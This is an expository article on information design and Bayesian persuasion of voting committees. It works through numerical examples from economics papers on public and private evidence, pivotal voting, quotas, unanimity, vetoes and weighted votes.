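The targeted experiment then rules out either "bad" or "mediocre". A mainly fears bad proposals, so "not bad" reassures her. But it also raises the chance that the proposal is mediocre, which B minds much more than A does. After "not mediocre", the positions are reversed. Alonso and Câmara call the first movement of beliefs a direction of common interest and the second a direction of opposing interest. They conclude that the sender's experiment creates the conflict by leaving the members uncertain in a way that makes them disagree.

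On average, A loses 0.30, B loses 0.10 and C gains 0.085. A breaks even on the proposals she votes for. Her whole loss comes from the 225 that B and C pass against her vote, on which she loses an average of 1.33.

For the sender, the three members are equivalent to one imaginary decision-maker who gains 1 from a good proposal, loses 0.5 from a mediocre one and loses 2 from a bad one. She has A's tolerance for mediocre proposals and B's tolerance for bad ones, so she is easier to persuade than either. Alonso and Câmara show that when all the members rank the states alike, such a decision-maker always exists and ranks the states in the same order. They call her a weak representative voter.

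The sender may not target the member who is easiest to persuade alone. In an example from the *On-Line Appendix*, one vote is enough to pass a proposal, A and B have the same payoffs as above, and the third member loses 0.8 from a mediocre proposal and 3 from a bad one. If she decided alone, the sender could win 34% of the time, more than with A or B. But his best design against the group uses "not bad" to win A's vote and "not mediocre" to win B's. It passes 37.5% of proposals, the third member never votes yes, and all three members lose on average.

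Disagreement doesn't always help him. Another example in the appendix has six members in two groups of three. They all want to approve in the same state, but evidence that is just enough to convince a member of one group convinces nobody in the other. If the quota is four, neither group can pass the proposal alone, so he has to convince members of both with the same result.

### Who can gain

These examples illustrate a general result that Alonso and Câmara prove. Suppose the group would reject the proposal without evidence, the quota $k$ is below unanimity, and the sender uses his best design. Then at most $k - 1$ members are better off, on average, than they would be with no evidence. In a group of nine with a quota of five, at most four members gain. Under simple majority, therefore, the sender's evidence never benefits a majority.

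Rejection gives everyone zero, so whether a member gains depends only on her average payoff across the proposals that pass. Suppose, for contradiction, that $k$ members gained under the sender's best design. He could replace all the results that lead to approval with a single "pass", and these $k$ members would each strictly prefer to vote yes on it. He could then also pass a few proposals that he now fails, keep all $k$ votes, and win more often, so the original design wasn't his best.

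The same argument shows when some members must lose. If a single "pass" message for all approved proposals would not meet the quota of $k$ votes, at least $n - k + 1$ of the $n$ members would vote no on it, because their average payoff across those proposals is negative. These members are strictly worse off than with no evidence. This happens whenever the sender can't reach his best approval rate without targeting different coalitions. It can't happen under unanimity, because every member has a veto, so nobody loses on average.

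Alonso and Câmara also conclude that every member can lose, even when all of them would make the same decision if they knew the state. Four states are enough to show this under majority rule. Suppose a proposal is sound with probability 10%, and each of three members gains 1 if it is. Otherwise it has one of three flaws, each with probability 30%. With each flaw, a different member loses 1 and the other two lose 0.1 each. All three would reject every flawed proposal if they knew the state.

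The sender's test reports the flaw if there is one, and otherwise reports one of the three at random. The members know this rule, so when the test reports the flaw that mainly hurts C, they believe there is a 90% chance that the proposal has it and a 10% chance that the proposal is sound. A and B each expect 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.01 and vote yes. C expects 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 and votes no. Two members vote yes whichever flaw the test reports, so the proposal always passes, even though all three would reject it 90% of the time if they knew the truth. Each member loses 0.26 on average, whereas with full evidence she would gain 0.1.

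### What the sender needs to know

To target coalitions, the sender has to know what each member stands to gain and lose. In the four-state example, the members who vote yes expect to gain only 0.01, so the sender would lose the vote if he were slightly wrong about either of them. Alonso and Câmara consider members whose payoffs also depend on a private factor that he can't observe when he designs the evidence. They find that if this factor is small, his evidence can still leave a majority strictly worse off under simple-majority voting. If it is large, he can predict their votes less reliably and may no longer be able to count on two votes after every result.

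The *On-Line Appendix* shows that privately learning the state before he chooses the experiment doesn't change the highest approval rate he can achieve. In the equilibrium that achieves this rate, he chooses the same experiment whatever he has learned, because the members would take any other choice as a sign that he knew the proposal was bad, and would reject it.

The sender may not need an experiment. Alonso and Câmara describe a version of the model in which he privately shows the state to an endorser, such as another politician, who then makes a public statement. Nothing forces the endorser to tell the truth, but the members know what the endorser wants and interpret the statement accordingly. If the sender can choose freely among endorsers, he can win as often as with his best experiment. The best choice is someone who favors the proposal less than the sender does but more than the members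 do. In general, this endorser's statement indicates which coalition should vote yes, rather than just supporting or opposing the proposal.

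## Private evidence and the member whose vote decides

Instead of public evidence, which all members see, the sender can use private evidence, which gives each member a result that no other member sees. He still announces the design, so the members know how he produces the results and how they are related. When there are only two states, beneficial and harmful, and the members would all agree if they knew the truth, private evidence lets him win with different majorities, but public evidence can't.

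When evidence is private, the other members' votes depend on results that a member hasn't seen. If those votes split so evenly that hers is pivotal, meaning it decides the outcome, she can learn something about the proposal from the split, and this can outweigh her own result. A sincere member ignores this information and votes on her own posterior. A strategic member votes for whatever would be best if she were pivotal, because otherwise her vote changes nothing.

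### Two yes votes for each harmful proposal

Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, use the example of a government that wants a committee of three to ban cars on certain days of the year. The ban needs two yes votes to pass. Each member initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the ban would benefit society, and she votes yes if the evidence raises that chance to at least 50%. These numbers are the same as the lone reviewer's, so with public evidence the three members vote as one reviewer would, and the government wins 60% of the time.

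Suppose the government instead hires three researchers who run the same noisy test independently, each reporting to one member. The test passes every beneficial proposal and 3/7 of the harmful ones. A member who sees a pass has a posterior of 50% and, if she is sincere, votes yes. A harmful proposal gets at least two passes with probability

$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{4}{7} + \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^3 \approx 39\%$$

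so the committee approves about 58% of proposals, slightly fewer than with public evidence.

The government does much better by correlating the results. It hires an honest economist, who reports the truth to one member chosen at random, and a partisan one, who reports to the other two. The partisan passes every beneficial proposal and 9/14 of the harmful ones. A given member sees a pass on a harmful proposal with probability 2/3 × 9/14, which is 3/7 again, so a pass still leaves her 50% sure that the proposal is beneficial. But whenever the partisan passes a harmful proposal, exactly two members see a pass, and two votes are enough to approve it. The committee therefore approves 30% + 70% × 9/14 = 75% of proposals.

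Out of 100 proposals, each member sees passes on the 30 beneficial ones. A pass persuades her only if she sees passes on at most 30 harmful ones, so the sender can get at most 90 yes votes on harmful proposals from the three members. All three designs reach this limit. The table shows how many of the 70 harmful proposals get each number of passes.

| Evidence | Three passes | Two | One | None | Approved, of all 100 |
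|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Private, independent | 5.5 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 13.1 | 57.6 |
| Private, correlated | 0 | 45 | 0 | 25 | 75 |

With public evidence, all three members vote yes on each harmful proposal that passes, although two votes are enough. Independent evidence also produces some unneeded third votes, and it wastes many more votes on harmful proposals that get a single yes and fail. The correlated design produces exactly two yes votes for each harmful proposal that passes. For $n$ identical sincere members, a quota of $k$ and a prior of $\mu$, Kerman and colleagues show that the sender's best approval rate is $\mu(n+k)/k$, or 100% if that is smaller.

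The correlated design leaves every member worse off, although they all want the same thing and each has interpreted her own result correctly. With no evidence, they reject everything and decide 70 of every 100 proposals correctly. Under the correlated design, they approve 45 harmful proposals and decide only 55 correctly.

### The swing voter's curse

The 75% depends on the members voting sincerely. Suppose one of them sees a pass and expects the other two to vote on their own results. If the proposal is beneficial, the others have also seen passes, and it will go through whatever she does. If it is harmful, exactly one of the others has seen a pass, and her vote decides the outcome. Her vote therefore matters only when the proposal is harmful, so she should vote no. If a right decision by the committee is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, her expected payoff after a pass is 1/2 from voting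 yes and 1 from voting no.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this problem the swing voter's curse in 1996. According to *Aggregating Information by Voting*, the name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner has outbid everyone else, which suggests that they overestimated the item's value.

If all three members responded by voting no after a pass, the committee would reject everything and be right about 70 proposals in 100, as it would be with no evidence. They can do better in another equilibrium, where one member always votes no and the other two follow their results. Each of those two is pivotal when the other has also seen a pass, which happens on 30 beneficial and 15 harmful proposals in every 100, so she is right to vote yes. The third member is pivotal only on harmful proposals, so she is right to vote no. The committee approves 45% of proposals and decides correctly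 on 85 in 100. The sender would have done better with public evidence.

### Separate draws from one test

The independent tests have the same flaw. They never fail a beneficial proposal, so a member who sees a pass never casts the deciding vote on one. If the sender wants all three members to follow their results, his tests have to fail some beneficial proposals so that a single vote sometimes decides the outcome on one. His best option is a test that passes about 78% of beneficial proposals and 28% of harmful ones. The committee then approves only about 40% of all proposals and decides correctly on about 83%.

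If one member always votes no, the sender can do better by showing the other two independent tests that pass every beneficial proposal and 65% of the harmful ones. After seeing a pass, each of them puts the chance of benefit at only about 40%, so a sincere member would vote no. A strategic member reasons that her vote matters only if the other has also seen a pass, and that two passes would put the chance of benefit at 50%. Both therefore vote yes after a pass, and since 43% of harmful proposals pass both tests, the sender again has a 60% chance of approval.

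Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, shows that if the members get separate draws from one announced test and vote strategically, the sender never does better than with public evidence and may do worse. In her example, a drug company has to convince several groups of scientists on a regulator's board, and she concludes that it should prefer running its tests in front of all of them to running a separate one for each group. With private results, each scientist also draws inferences from how the others would have to vote for her own vote to matter, which makes her beliefs harder to steer. Wang also gives a condition on the members' preferences under which they do at least as well with separate results as with public evidence.

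### Sending one pass too many

With correlated evidence, the sender can avoid the swing voter's curse. Kerman and colleagues look for the best design under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, meaning that each member does best to vote on her own posterior if she expects the others to do the same. In that design, when the proposal is harmful, the sender gives passes to one more member than the quota requires. No single vote then decides the outcome, so no member has a reason to vote against her posterior.

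The extra pass uses up some of his misplaced yes votes, so his approval rate falls to

$$\min\left\{\frac{n+k+1}{k+1}\,\mu,\ 1\right\}$$

In the committee of three, one more than the quota is all three members, so the design is the same as public evidence, and the formula gives (6/3) × 30% = 60%. The sender gains nothing from private evidence with this quota.

The sender can also reach 60% with three members by making every yes vote decisive. For each beneficial proposal, he gives passes to two members chosen at random. He does the same for 30 of the 70 harmful ones and gives no passes on the other 40. Each member sees 20 passes on beneficial proposals and 20 on harmful ones, and her vote decides all 40 of these proposals. Her chance of being right when she votes yes is 50%, so she is just willing to do so.

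With five members and a quota of three, the formula gives (9/4) × 30% = 67.5%. Out of 100 proposals, all five members see a pass on each of the 30 beneficial ones. Four of the five, chosen at random, see a pass on 37.5 of the harmful proposals, and nobody sees a pass on the remaining 32.5. Each member therefore sees a pass on 4/5 × 37.5 = 30 harmful proposals, so a proposal is beneficial with probability 50% when she sees a pass. If she switches to no, at least three yes votes remain. A member who is the only one to see a fail knows that the proposal is harmful, but she can't stop it, because the other four vote yes.

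Five sincere members would approve 80% of proposals if the sender gave only three passes on each harmful proposal. Making sincere voting an equilibrium therefore lowers his approval rate by 12.5 percentage points, but the rate is still 7.5 points higher than with public evidence. The loss shrinks as the group grows and disappears in a very large electorate.

The committee of five decides correctly on 62.5 proposals in 100, fewer than the 70 it would get right with no evidence. This happens in equilibrium, so unlike the 75%, it can't be explained by members failing to consider when their votes decide the outcome.

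The equilibrium is weak, though. Each member votes yes because her vote makes no difference, and the same reasoning supports almost any behavior. If all five always voted yes, for example, nobody could change the outcome by switching to no. In the published version of *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023) say that the sender's best equilibrium is the one in which everybody votes yes whatever message she gets. They find this unappealing, so they concentrate on equilibria in which members vote sincerely. A stricter approach is to require that a yes vote sometimes affects the outcome.

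### A lenient member, a strict one and one in between

*Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) takes this approach. Its example is a university department voting on a job candidate whom the search committee wants to hire regardless of his quality. Every member wants to hire a good candidate and reject a bad one, but some need more convincing than others. A member votes yes only if there is some chance that her vote is decisive and, assuming it is, she thinks the candidate is good enough. Private evidence still beats public evidence under this requirement, provided that the members differ.

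Suppose a group of three members needs two votes to approve a proposal, and the prior probability that the proposal is beneficial is 50%. Each member gains 1 if the group approves a beneficial proposal. If it approves a harmful one, the lenient member loses 1.5, the middle member 3 and the strict member 6. Deciding alone, they would need posteriors of at least 60%, 75% and about 86%, respectively, to approve.

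With public evidence, the sender has to convince the middle member. The sender wins approval for every beneficial proposal and a third of the harmful ones, so every member is 75% sure that an approved proposal is beneficial. That is just enough to convince the middle member. The lenient member needed only 60%, and Chan and colleagues regard the excess evidence as wasted on her.

Private evidence lets him use it elsewhere. He sends each member a recommendation to approve or reject. If the proposal is beneficial, he recommends approval to the lenient and middle members with probability 0.6 and to the middle and strict members with probability 0.4. If it is harmful, he recommends approval to the lenient and middle members with probability 1/3, to the lenient and strict members with probability 1/15, and to nobody otherwise. In 300 proposals, this gives:

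| Who receives "approve" | Beneficial | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient and middle | 90 | 50 |
| Middle and strict | 60 | 0 |
| Lenient and strict | 0 | 10 |
| Nobody | 0 | 90 |

Since exactly two members receive "approve" on every proposal that goes through, each of them is pivotal whenever she follows the recommendation. To check that she is willing to, it is enough to add up what she gains and loses on the proposals where she receives "approve":

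- The lenient member gains 1 on 90 beneficial proposals and loses 1.5 on 60 harmful ones, and 90 − 90 = 0.
- The middle member gains 1 on 150 and loses 3 on 50, and 150 − 150 = 0.
- The strict member gains 1 on 60 and loses 6 on 10, and 60 − 60 = 0.

All three members are barely willing to vote yes. A member who receives "reject" is never pivotal, because the other two either both vote yes or both vote no. The committee approves 60 of the 150 harmful proposals (2/5 instead of 1/3), which raises the overall approval rate from 66.7% to 70%.

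The sender gets the extra ten approvals by replacing the lenient member with the strict member in the majority on 60 beneficial proposals. The lenient member will still follow a recommendation to approve, and the strict member becomes willing to follow one too. The sender can then pass ten harmful proposals with the votes of these two. Neither would vote yes if she knew who the other yes voter was, because the two form a majority together only on harmful proposals. The design therefore fails if members can compare their recommendations before voting.

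With public evidence, the lenient member gains 0.25 per proposal on average, the middle member breaks even and the strict member loses 0.5. With private evidence, the lenient member's gain falls to 0.2, the middle member loses 0.1 and the strict member loses 0.7, so two of the three are worse off than with no evidence. In Alonso and Câmara's examples, public evidence made a majority lose only when there were at least three states.

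In larger committees, Chan and colleagues find that the sender still wins with exactly the required number of yes votes, but he varies who casts them, so the members who sometimes receive a recommendation to approve can outnumber the quota. These are the most lenient members, and he ignores those who are too hard to convince. How much he gains from private evidence depends on how much the members differ. If the strict member lost 60 instead of 6, the committee would approve about 34% of harmful proposals, hardly more than with public evidence. If all three members had the same threshold, he would have nothing to reallocate and would gain nothing from private evidence. The same is true of Kerman and colleagues' example with five identical members, where the 67.5% falls back to 60% once each yes vote has to matter.

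### Winning 99.3% of the time

Chan and colleagues also assume that the evidence is monotone. Roughly, this means that when the sender recommends approval to more members, the proposal must look at least as good to someone who can see all the recommendations. To defend this assumption, they describe a sender who has a stock of independent tests and decides which results to show each member. Such a sender can convince more members only if more of the results are good.

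A sender who can correlate the messages as he likes need not obey this rule. Without it, they show, he can get as close as he likes to certain approval, whatever the members' thresholds. A simple version of their construction works on the original committee of three, with a 30% prior and a 50% threshold. With probability 99%, the sender recommends approval to everyone without looking at the proposal. With probability 1%, he finds out the truth. If the proposal is beneficial, he recommends approval to two members chosen at random, and if it is harmful, to none. In 10,000 proposals the counts are:

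| Who receives "approve" | Beneficial | Harmful | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,970 | 6,930 | Approved |
| Two at random | 30 | 0 | Approved |
| Nobody | 0 | 70 | Rejected |

The committee approves 9,930 of the 10,000 proposals, or 99.3%, and decides correctly on 3,070. If it had no evidence and rejected everything, it would decide correctly on 7,000.

A member receives "approve" on 9,920 proposals, of which 2,990 are beneficial. Her posterior probability that such a proposal is beneficial is therefore 30.1%, far below the 50% at which she would want to approve, but she still votes yes. If all three members received "approve", the other two will pass the proposal without her. Her vote matters only if exactly one other member received "approve", which happens only when the proposal is beneficial. Voting yes can do good and no harm, so she strictly prefers it. If she alone always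 voted no, 9,910 proposals would still pass, and she would block only 20, all of them beneficial.

The lone reviewer was safe from this because her posteriors have to average to the prior. This member's posteriors, 30.1% after "approve" and 12.5% after the rare "reject", also have a weighted average equal to the 30% prior. But she acts on her belief about the proposals where she is pivotal, and that belief doesn't have to average to the prior. The sender can put all the bad news on proposals where her vote doesn't change the outcome.

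Bardhi and Guo's *Modes of Persuasion Toward Unanimous Consent* reaches a similar conclusion for members who each care about a different aspect of a project. Under any rule short of unanimity, the sender wins with certainty if each member's evidence can depend on every aspect. Any design with certain approval has another close to it in which every member is sometimes pivotal and strictly prefers to follow a recommendation to approve. The sender can win with certainty even if he must draw the members' results independently, which seems to conflict with Wang's result. One difference is that he can design a different test for each member, while Wang's members get separate draws from the same test. If each member's evidence can depend only on her own aspect, the sender can no longer be certain of winning.

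The 99.3% figure comes from only one equilibrium. Another is for all three members to always vote no, since none of them is then ever pivotal, and in that equilibrium the sender never wins. Sincere members would also reject everything, since 30.1% is below their threshold. The design therefore works only on members who consider when their votes matter, unlike the 75% design, which works only on members who ignore this.

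One member could also break the scheme by making it known that she will always vote no. Approval would then need both of the other members, so each would be pivotal whenever the other voted yes, including on the 9,900 proposals that the sender recommended without looking. Only 30% of those are beneficial, so both members would vote no as well. Once they do, she has no reason to go back on her word. In the public examples, by contrast, a member who refused on her own achieved nothing, and a promise by two members to refuse would not have held.

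The equilibrium also requires the members to be extremely reliable. Suppose each of the others, on receiving "approve", sometimes votes no by mistake. A member could then be pivotal on one of the 9,900 proposals, most of which are harmful. If the others slip more than about one time in 400, she does better by voting no. The sender can allow for more mistakes by looking at the proposal more often, but he wins less often:

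| Share of proposals recommended to all without looking | Approval if nobody slips | Highest slip rate at which a member still votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 25% |
| 90% | 93% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.25% |

A real committee seems unlikely to approve 99.3% of proposals this way, because each member would have to reason her way to a yes vote that her own evidence opposes. The 65% design is more plausible because members would follow it even if they expected each other to make many mistakes, and it still outperforms public evidence.

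### When a yes vote has a price

All of these designs assume that a member loses nothing by voting yes on a proposal that would have passed anyway. In practice she might, for instance if her vote is on record and the proposal turns out badly. Even a tiny loss would make the 99.3% design fail. A member's vote changes the outcome on 20 of the 9,920 proposals on which she receives "approve", so she votes no if her loss from a yes vote is more than 0.2% of what she gains when a beneficial proposal is approved.

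Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) include such a cost in their model in *Pivotal persuasion*, and the cost is higher for some members than for others. They find that the sender can't be certain of winning if no member, deciding alone, would vote yes without persuasion.

A short calculation for the committee of three shows how a cost limits the sender. Let a member gain 1 from a beneficial approval and pay $c$ for each yes vote. For her to follow the recommendations, the gains from the votes that decide have to cover the cost of all her yes votes. The members are pivotal yes voters only on proposals that get exactly two votes, and at most 30% of proposals are beneficial, so their gains add up to at most 2 × 0.3 per proposal. Every approval takes at least two yes votes, so if $P$ is the approval rate, their costs add up to at least $2cP$. Therefore

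$$P \le \frac{0.3}{c}$$

If a yes vote costs half as much as a beneficial approval is worth, no design can get approval more than 60% of the time. The limit falls below 100% when $c$ is more than 0.3. This threshold fits the condition in Chan and colleagues' result if a member can lose only the cost of voting, because a lone member with a 30% prior would then vote yes without persuasion only if $c$ were less than 0.3.

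The sender can still win most of the time when costs are smaller. If a yes vote costs 5% of the benefit, he can recommend approval to everyone on 79% of proposals without examining them and find out the truth about the rest, and he wins 85% of the time. At 10%, he can recommend approval without examining the proposal 64% of the time, and he wins 75% of the time. According to *Costly Participation Supplement*, a sender can still manipulate a large electorate in which voting is costly if the voters' own information is imprecise enough.

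Private evidence also keeps its advantage over public evidence in *Pivotal persuasion*. The sender gains by treating members differently according to how much they lose by voting yes. Under his best design, the members who lose least are the most likely to vote for a harmful proposal.

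## How the voting rule changes what the sender can do

A lone reviewer with a 50% threshold gains nothing from the sender's test, but she would decide correctly about 97% of the time if she could commit to a 90% threshold. Alonso and Câmara note that such a reviewer may do better by delegating the decision to someone with different preferences, who will get more information from the sender. A voting body can do something similar by raising its quota, because the sender then has to convince members who are harder to persuade.

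In the earlier example, the three members need a 50%, a 60% and a 90% chance of benefit before they vote yes, the evidence is public, and the prior is 30%. If the quota is one, the sender needs only the first member's vote and can get 30 harmful proposals approved out of every 100 considered, as he could with the lone reviewer. This number falls to 20 with a quota of two and to 3.3 with a quota of three. The committee approves every beneficial proposal under all three quotas, so its share of correct decisions rises from 70% to 80% to about 97%.

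The improvement comes entirely from the sender changing his test in response to the quota. If he kept the first test, a quota of two would make the committee reject every proposal, including the 30 beneficial ones.

### Which quota the members would choose

A higher quota has no drawback in this example because the members agree about which proposals are good. When they disagree, the stricter members block proposals that the others want. Alonso and Câmara describe this as a trade-off between control and information.

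Suppose that 20% of proposals are excellent, 30% are fair and 50% are poor. All three members gain 1 from an excellent proposal. The lenient member gains 0.5 from a fair one and loses 1 from a poor one. The middle member loses 0.5 and 2, and the strict member loses 2 and 4. With no evidence they reject everything. With the sender's best public evidence, their average payoffs are:

| Quota | Approved | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
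|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0 | −0.65 | −1.80 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +0.325 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 30% | +0.25 | +0.15 | 0 |

The lenient member does worst when her vote alone is enough, because the sender then adds poor proposals until she gains nothing from approving. She does best with a quota of two, since the sender has to satisfy the middle member and can pass very few poor proposals. With a quota of three, the sender also needs the strict member's vote, so two thirds of the fair proposals fail, even though the lenient member would like to approve them.

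Under unanimity (the bottom row), every member does at least as well on average as with no evidence, because each has a veto.

If a simple majority would reject the proposal without evidence, most members weakly prefer unanimity to simple majority. Under simple majority, the sender's best evidence benefits at most a minority, so most members get a payoff of zero or less, whereas under unanimity they get zero or more. This argument holds however much the members' interests differ, but it fails if a simple majority would approve without evidence. For example, a proposal that is certain to help two of three members and harm the third passes under simple majority but never under unanimity, so the two who benefit prefer simple majority.

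Alonso and Câmara can say more when the members rank the states in the same order, as these three do. Each member then has single-peaked preferences over quotas, meaning that her payoff rises up to some quota and falls after it (it may also stay level). The argument runs as follows:

1. The sender can treat the group as one imaginary decision-maker, and his best design for her has a cutoff state.
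2. A higher quota makes the imaginary decision-maker tougher, so the cutoff moves up or stays where it is.
3. A member gains from a higher cutoff while the cutoff state is one she would reject, and loses once it is one she would approve.

Most members weakly prefer unanimity to simple majority, again assuming that a simple majority would reject without evidence. If their preferences are single-peaked, these members also weakly prefer every other supermajority rule to simple majority.

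Members' preferences over quotas can stop being single-peaked when they rank the states differently, even if they would all vote the same way on learning the truth. Suppose that out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are good, 450 are unsafe and 450 are too expensive. Each member gains 1 from a good proposal. X loses 10 from an unsafe one and 0.5 from an expensive one, while Y and Z each lose 1 from an unsafe one and 10 from an expensive one. If one vote is enough, the sender convinces X by passing the good proposals and 200 expensive ones, and X breaks even. With a quota of two, he convinces Y and Z by passing the good proposals and 100 unsafe ones, and X loses 0.9 on average across all 1,000 proposals. With a quota of three, he must convince X as well, and X breaks even again. X therefore prefers a quota of one or three to a quota of two.

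If the members rank the states alike and would also agree under full information, all of them weakly prefer unanimity to any other quota. The cutoff state is then always one that everybody would reject, because otherwise the sender could pass more proposals without losing votes. Every rise in the cutoff therefore helps everyone. The committee that judged good, mediocre and bad proposals in Alonso and Câmara's second example fits this description. The sender can pass 160 bad proposals in 1,000 if the quota is one, 75 if it is two and 25 if it is three. As the quota rises from one to three, A's average payoff goes from −0.81 to −0.30 to 0, and B's from −0.27 to −0.10 to 0. Even C, the easiest to persuade, goes from 0 to 0.085 to 0.135.

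According to Alonso and Câmara, both results for members who rank the states alike still hold if the sender privately learns the state before choosing his experiment, or if he cares about the proposal's quality and ranks the states as the members do. They add that a body can't pick a new quota for each proposal, but it can set one for each recurring kind of decision. For example, if prosecutors are usually keener on conviction than jurors, a higher quota for juries would draw better evidence from prosecutors.

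In practice, unanimity lets a member who never approves anything block every proposal. It also doesn't guarantee useful evidence. In Alonso and Câmara's first example, where each state has one winner and two losers, no evidence can satisfy all three members at once, so unanimity protects them only by making approval impossible.

### Unanimity when members judge different aspects

Bardhi and Guo study unanimity in more detail. In their model, each member cares about her own aspect of a project. She gains 1 from approval if that aspect is good for her and loses an amount that varies by member if it is bad. Aspects may be correlated across members. For example, a trade association may need several regulators to approve a project, each with her own area of responsibility.

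Under unanimity, it makes no difference whether the evidence is public or private. A member's vote matters only if everyone else votes yes, so she votes as if she knew that the others had all received a recommendation to approve. The sender therefore can't use the method behind the 99.3% design, which relied on proposals that would pass whether or not a given member voted for them.

The subject of each member's evidence does matter. In Bardhi and Guo's terms, persuasion is general when the evidence shown to each member can depend on every aspect, and individual when it can depend only on her own.

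Under general persuasion, the sender leaves the strictest members indifferent, and only the most lenient ones can gain. Whenever a member benefits from the approved projects, the sender has given up a chance to pass more bad ones, and Bardhi and Guo show that he loses more when that member is strict than when she is lenient. In the extreme case, all members care about the same aspect, so the sender has to satisfy only the strictest one, and the others benefit from her presence. In the committee with thresholds of 50%, 60% and 90%, the strictest member breaks even under unanimity, while the other two gain about 0.27 and 0.25 if a beneficial approval is worth 1 to each.

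Under individual persuasion, a member learns about her aspect from her own evidence and from the others' approval. If the aspects are independent, she learns nothing from the others' approval, so the sender persuades each member separately and no member gains or loses on average. If the aspects are identical, he can persuade the strictest member, and the rest will approve whenever she does.

In intermediate cases, the sender may give the strictest member perfect information. In one of Bardhi and Guo's examples, three members lose 41, 40 and 39 by approving when their own aspects are bad, so each must be about 97.5% sure that her aspect is good before she approves. All three aspects are good 24% of the time, all bad 72% of the time, and mixed the other 4%. Under the sender's best individual evidence, the first member learns whether her aspect is good. The second and third members still receive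 a recommendation to approve 61% and 64% of the time, respectively, when their own aspects are bad.

The sender tells the first member more than he needs to because this makes the other two easier to persuade. The second member starts out about 26% sure that her own aspect is good. If the first member approves, the first aspect is certainly good. Given this and the third member's approval, the second member becomes about 96% sure that her own aspect is good. Her evidence then has to screen out only about 39% of the projects that are bad for her.

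The project passes about 24.9% of the time. The first member gains about 0.25, nearly as much as she would get by deciding alone with full information, and the other two break even. General persuasion would raise the approval rate only slightly, to about 25.5%, but none of the three members would gain. Most of the benefit of restricting each member to evidence about her own aspect goes to the strictest one.

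Bardhi and Guo call such a member an information guard. The sender uses one only when the correlation is moderate and there are at least three members, so that her approval affects enough others. With weak correlation, the others learn too little from her approval, and with strong correlation, he can convince them without informing her fully. The members must also be able to see how he produces one another's evidence. If each saw only her own test, he could make the guard's test slightly less accurate without the others noticing, and she would still follow it.

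When approval must be unanimous, the strictest member never does worse under individual persuasion than under general persuasion, the sender never does better, and the more lenient members may prefer either. If the quota is below unanimity, every member strictly prefers individual persuasion, because only general persuasion lets the sender win with certainty. To win in every state with individual evidence, the sender would need enough members to approve whether their own aspects were good or bad. Those members would then learn nothing from their evidence and would reject the project based on their prior beliefs.

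### Weighted votes and vetoes

In some bodies the members have unequal numbers of votes. Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Information design for weighted voting*, use the example of a chief executive who wants shareholders to approve an acquisition. The shareholders think there is a one in three chance that it would be profitable, and each votes yes if her own evidence raises this to at least 50%. There are seven votes, and approval takes four. Public evidence wins two thirds of the time, however the votes are distributed. Private evidence gives the following results:

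| Votes held by each shareholder | Approval with private evidence |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 91.7% |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 88.9% |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 66.7% |

Each shareholder can receive a favorable report on at most half of the unprofitable acquisitions, or she would stop finding such reports convincing. In the first row, the executive sends favorable reports on half of the unprofitable acquisitions to the largest shareholder and one of the four small ones, choosing each small shareholder equally often. Each small shareholder has then received a favorable report on one eighth of the unprofitable acquisitions, so the executive can send all four favorable reports on another three eighths. They can approve these without the largest shareholder, which brings the total that pass to seven eighths.

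In the third row, the executive can't win without the largest shareholder, so he can't pass more than half of the unprofitable acquisitions. Kerman and Tenev prove that if members vote sincerely, public evidence is the sender's best choice exactly when some member has a veto. They apply this to the United Nations Security Council, where the permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones. By their result, approaching the members privately would help a lobbyist only on procedural votes.

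As with equal votes, the sender can lose some of his advantage if sincere voting has to be an equilibrium. In another of Kerman and Tenev's examples, three members hold six votes each, three hold five each, and the quota is 17. Requiring sincere voting to be an equilibrium lowers the sender's approval rate from 93% to 76%, which is still above the 67% he would get with public evidence.

A veto also works if members consider when their votes matter. The holder can keep the status quo by always voting no, so she can't be worse off than with no evidence. In the acquisition example, this caps approval at two thirds. But the veto protects only its holder. In the committee that judges excellent, fair and poor proposals, if the quota were two and the middle member had a veto, the strict member would still lose 0.5.

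### Standards of evidence fixed in advance

Members could do even better than under unanimity by promising to reject proposals that lack full evidence. In the committee that judges good, mediocre and bad proposals, full evidence would be worth 0.2 to each member, while unanimity gives A and B nothing. Alonso and Câmara consider a promise to keep the status quo unless the sender provides full evidence, and to decide by simple majority if he does. If the sender believed this promise, he would provide full evidence, because he could not win with less, and he would win 20% of the time.

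Suppose the sender tests the promise by running an experiment that passes all 200 good proposals in 1,000 and 50 of the 700 bad ones. A proposal that passes has an 80% chance of being good. B expects to gain 0.4 from approving it and C expects to gain 0.6, while A expects to lose 0.4. The promise was meant to influence the sender's choice of experiment, which he has already made. Keeping the promise now would only deny B and C a proposal they want, and they have enough votes to approve it. A sender who expects them to approve it will ignore the promise from the start.

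A could try to enforce a written version of the promise, but Alonso and Câmara think it would usually be hard to prove in court that the evidence was not informative enough. Showing that a proposal got too few votes is much easier, so a quota is a more credible commitment than a standard of evidence. This advantage depends on the quota being hard to change. If B and C could lower it by simple majority after seeing the evidence, they would have the same reason to do so as to break the promise.

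Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, assume that a single decision-maker can keep such promises and ask which one she should make. If she knows what the sender wants and which tests he can run, she can name the best available test and threaten to take the action he likes least if he runs any other. This works badly if she is wrong about which tests he can run. For example, a reviewer who insists on a perfect test from a sender who can't run one will reject every beneficial proposal.

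They recommend a different kind of rule when the receiver knows neither the sender's preferences nor his tests. They call it a quota rule, but the quota is a fixed share of decisions instead of a number of yes votes. For example, a chief executive might announce that she will dismiss 10% of a division's staff whatever the manager's evaluations show, and use the evaluations only to decide whom to dismiss. The manager can't change the number of dismissals, so any preference he has for a larger or smaller team no longer affects how he designs the evaluations.

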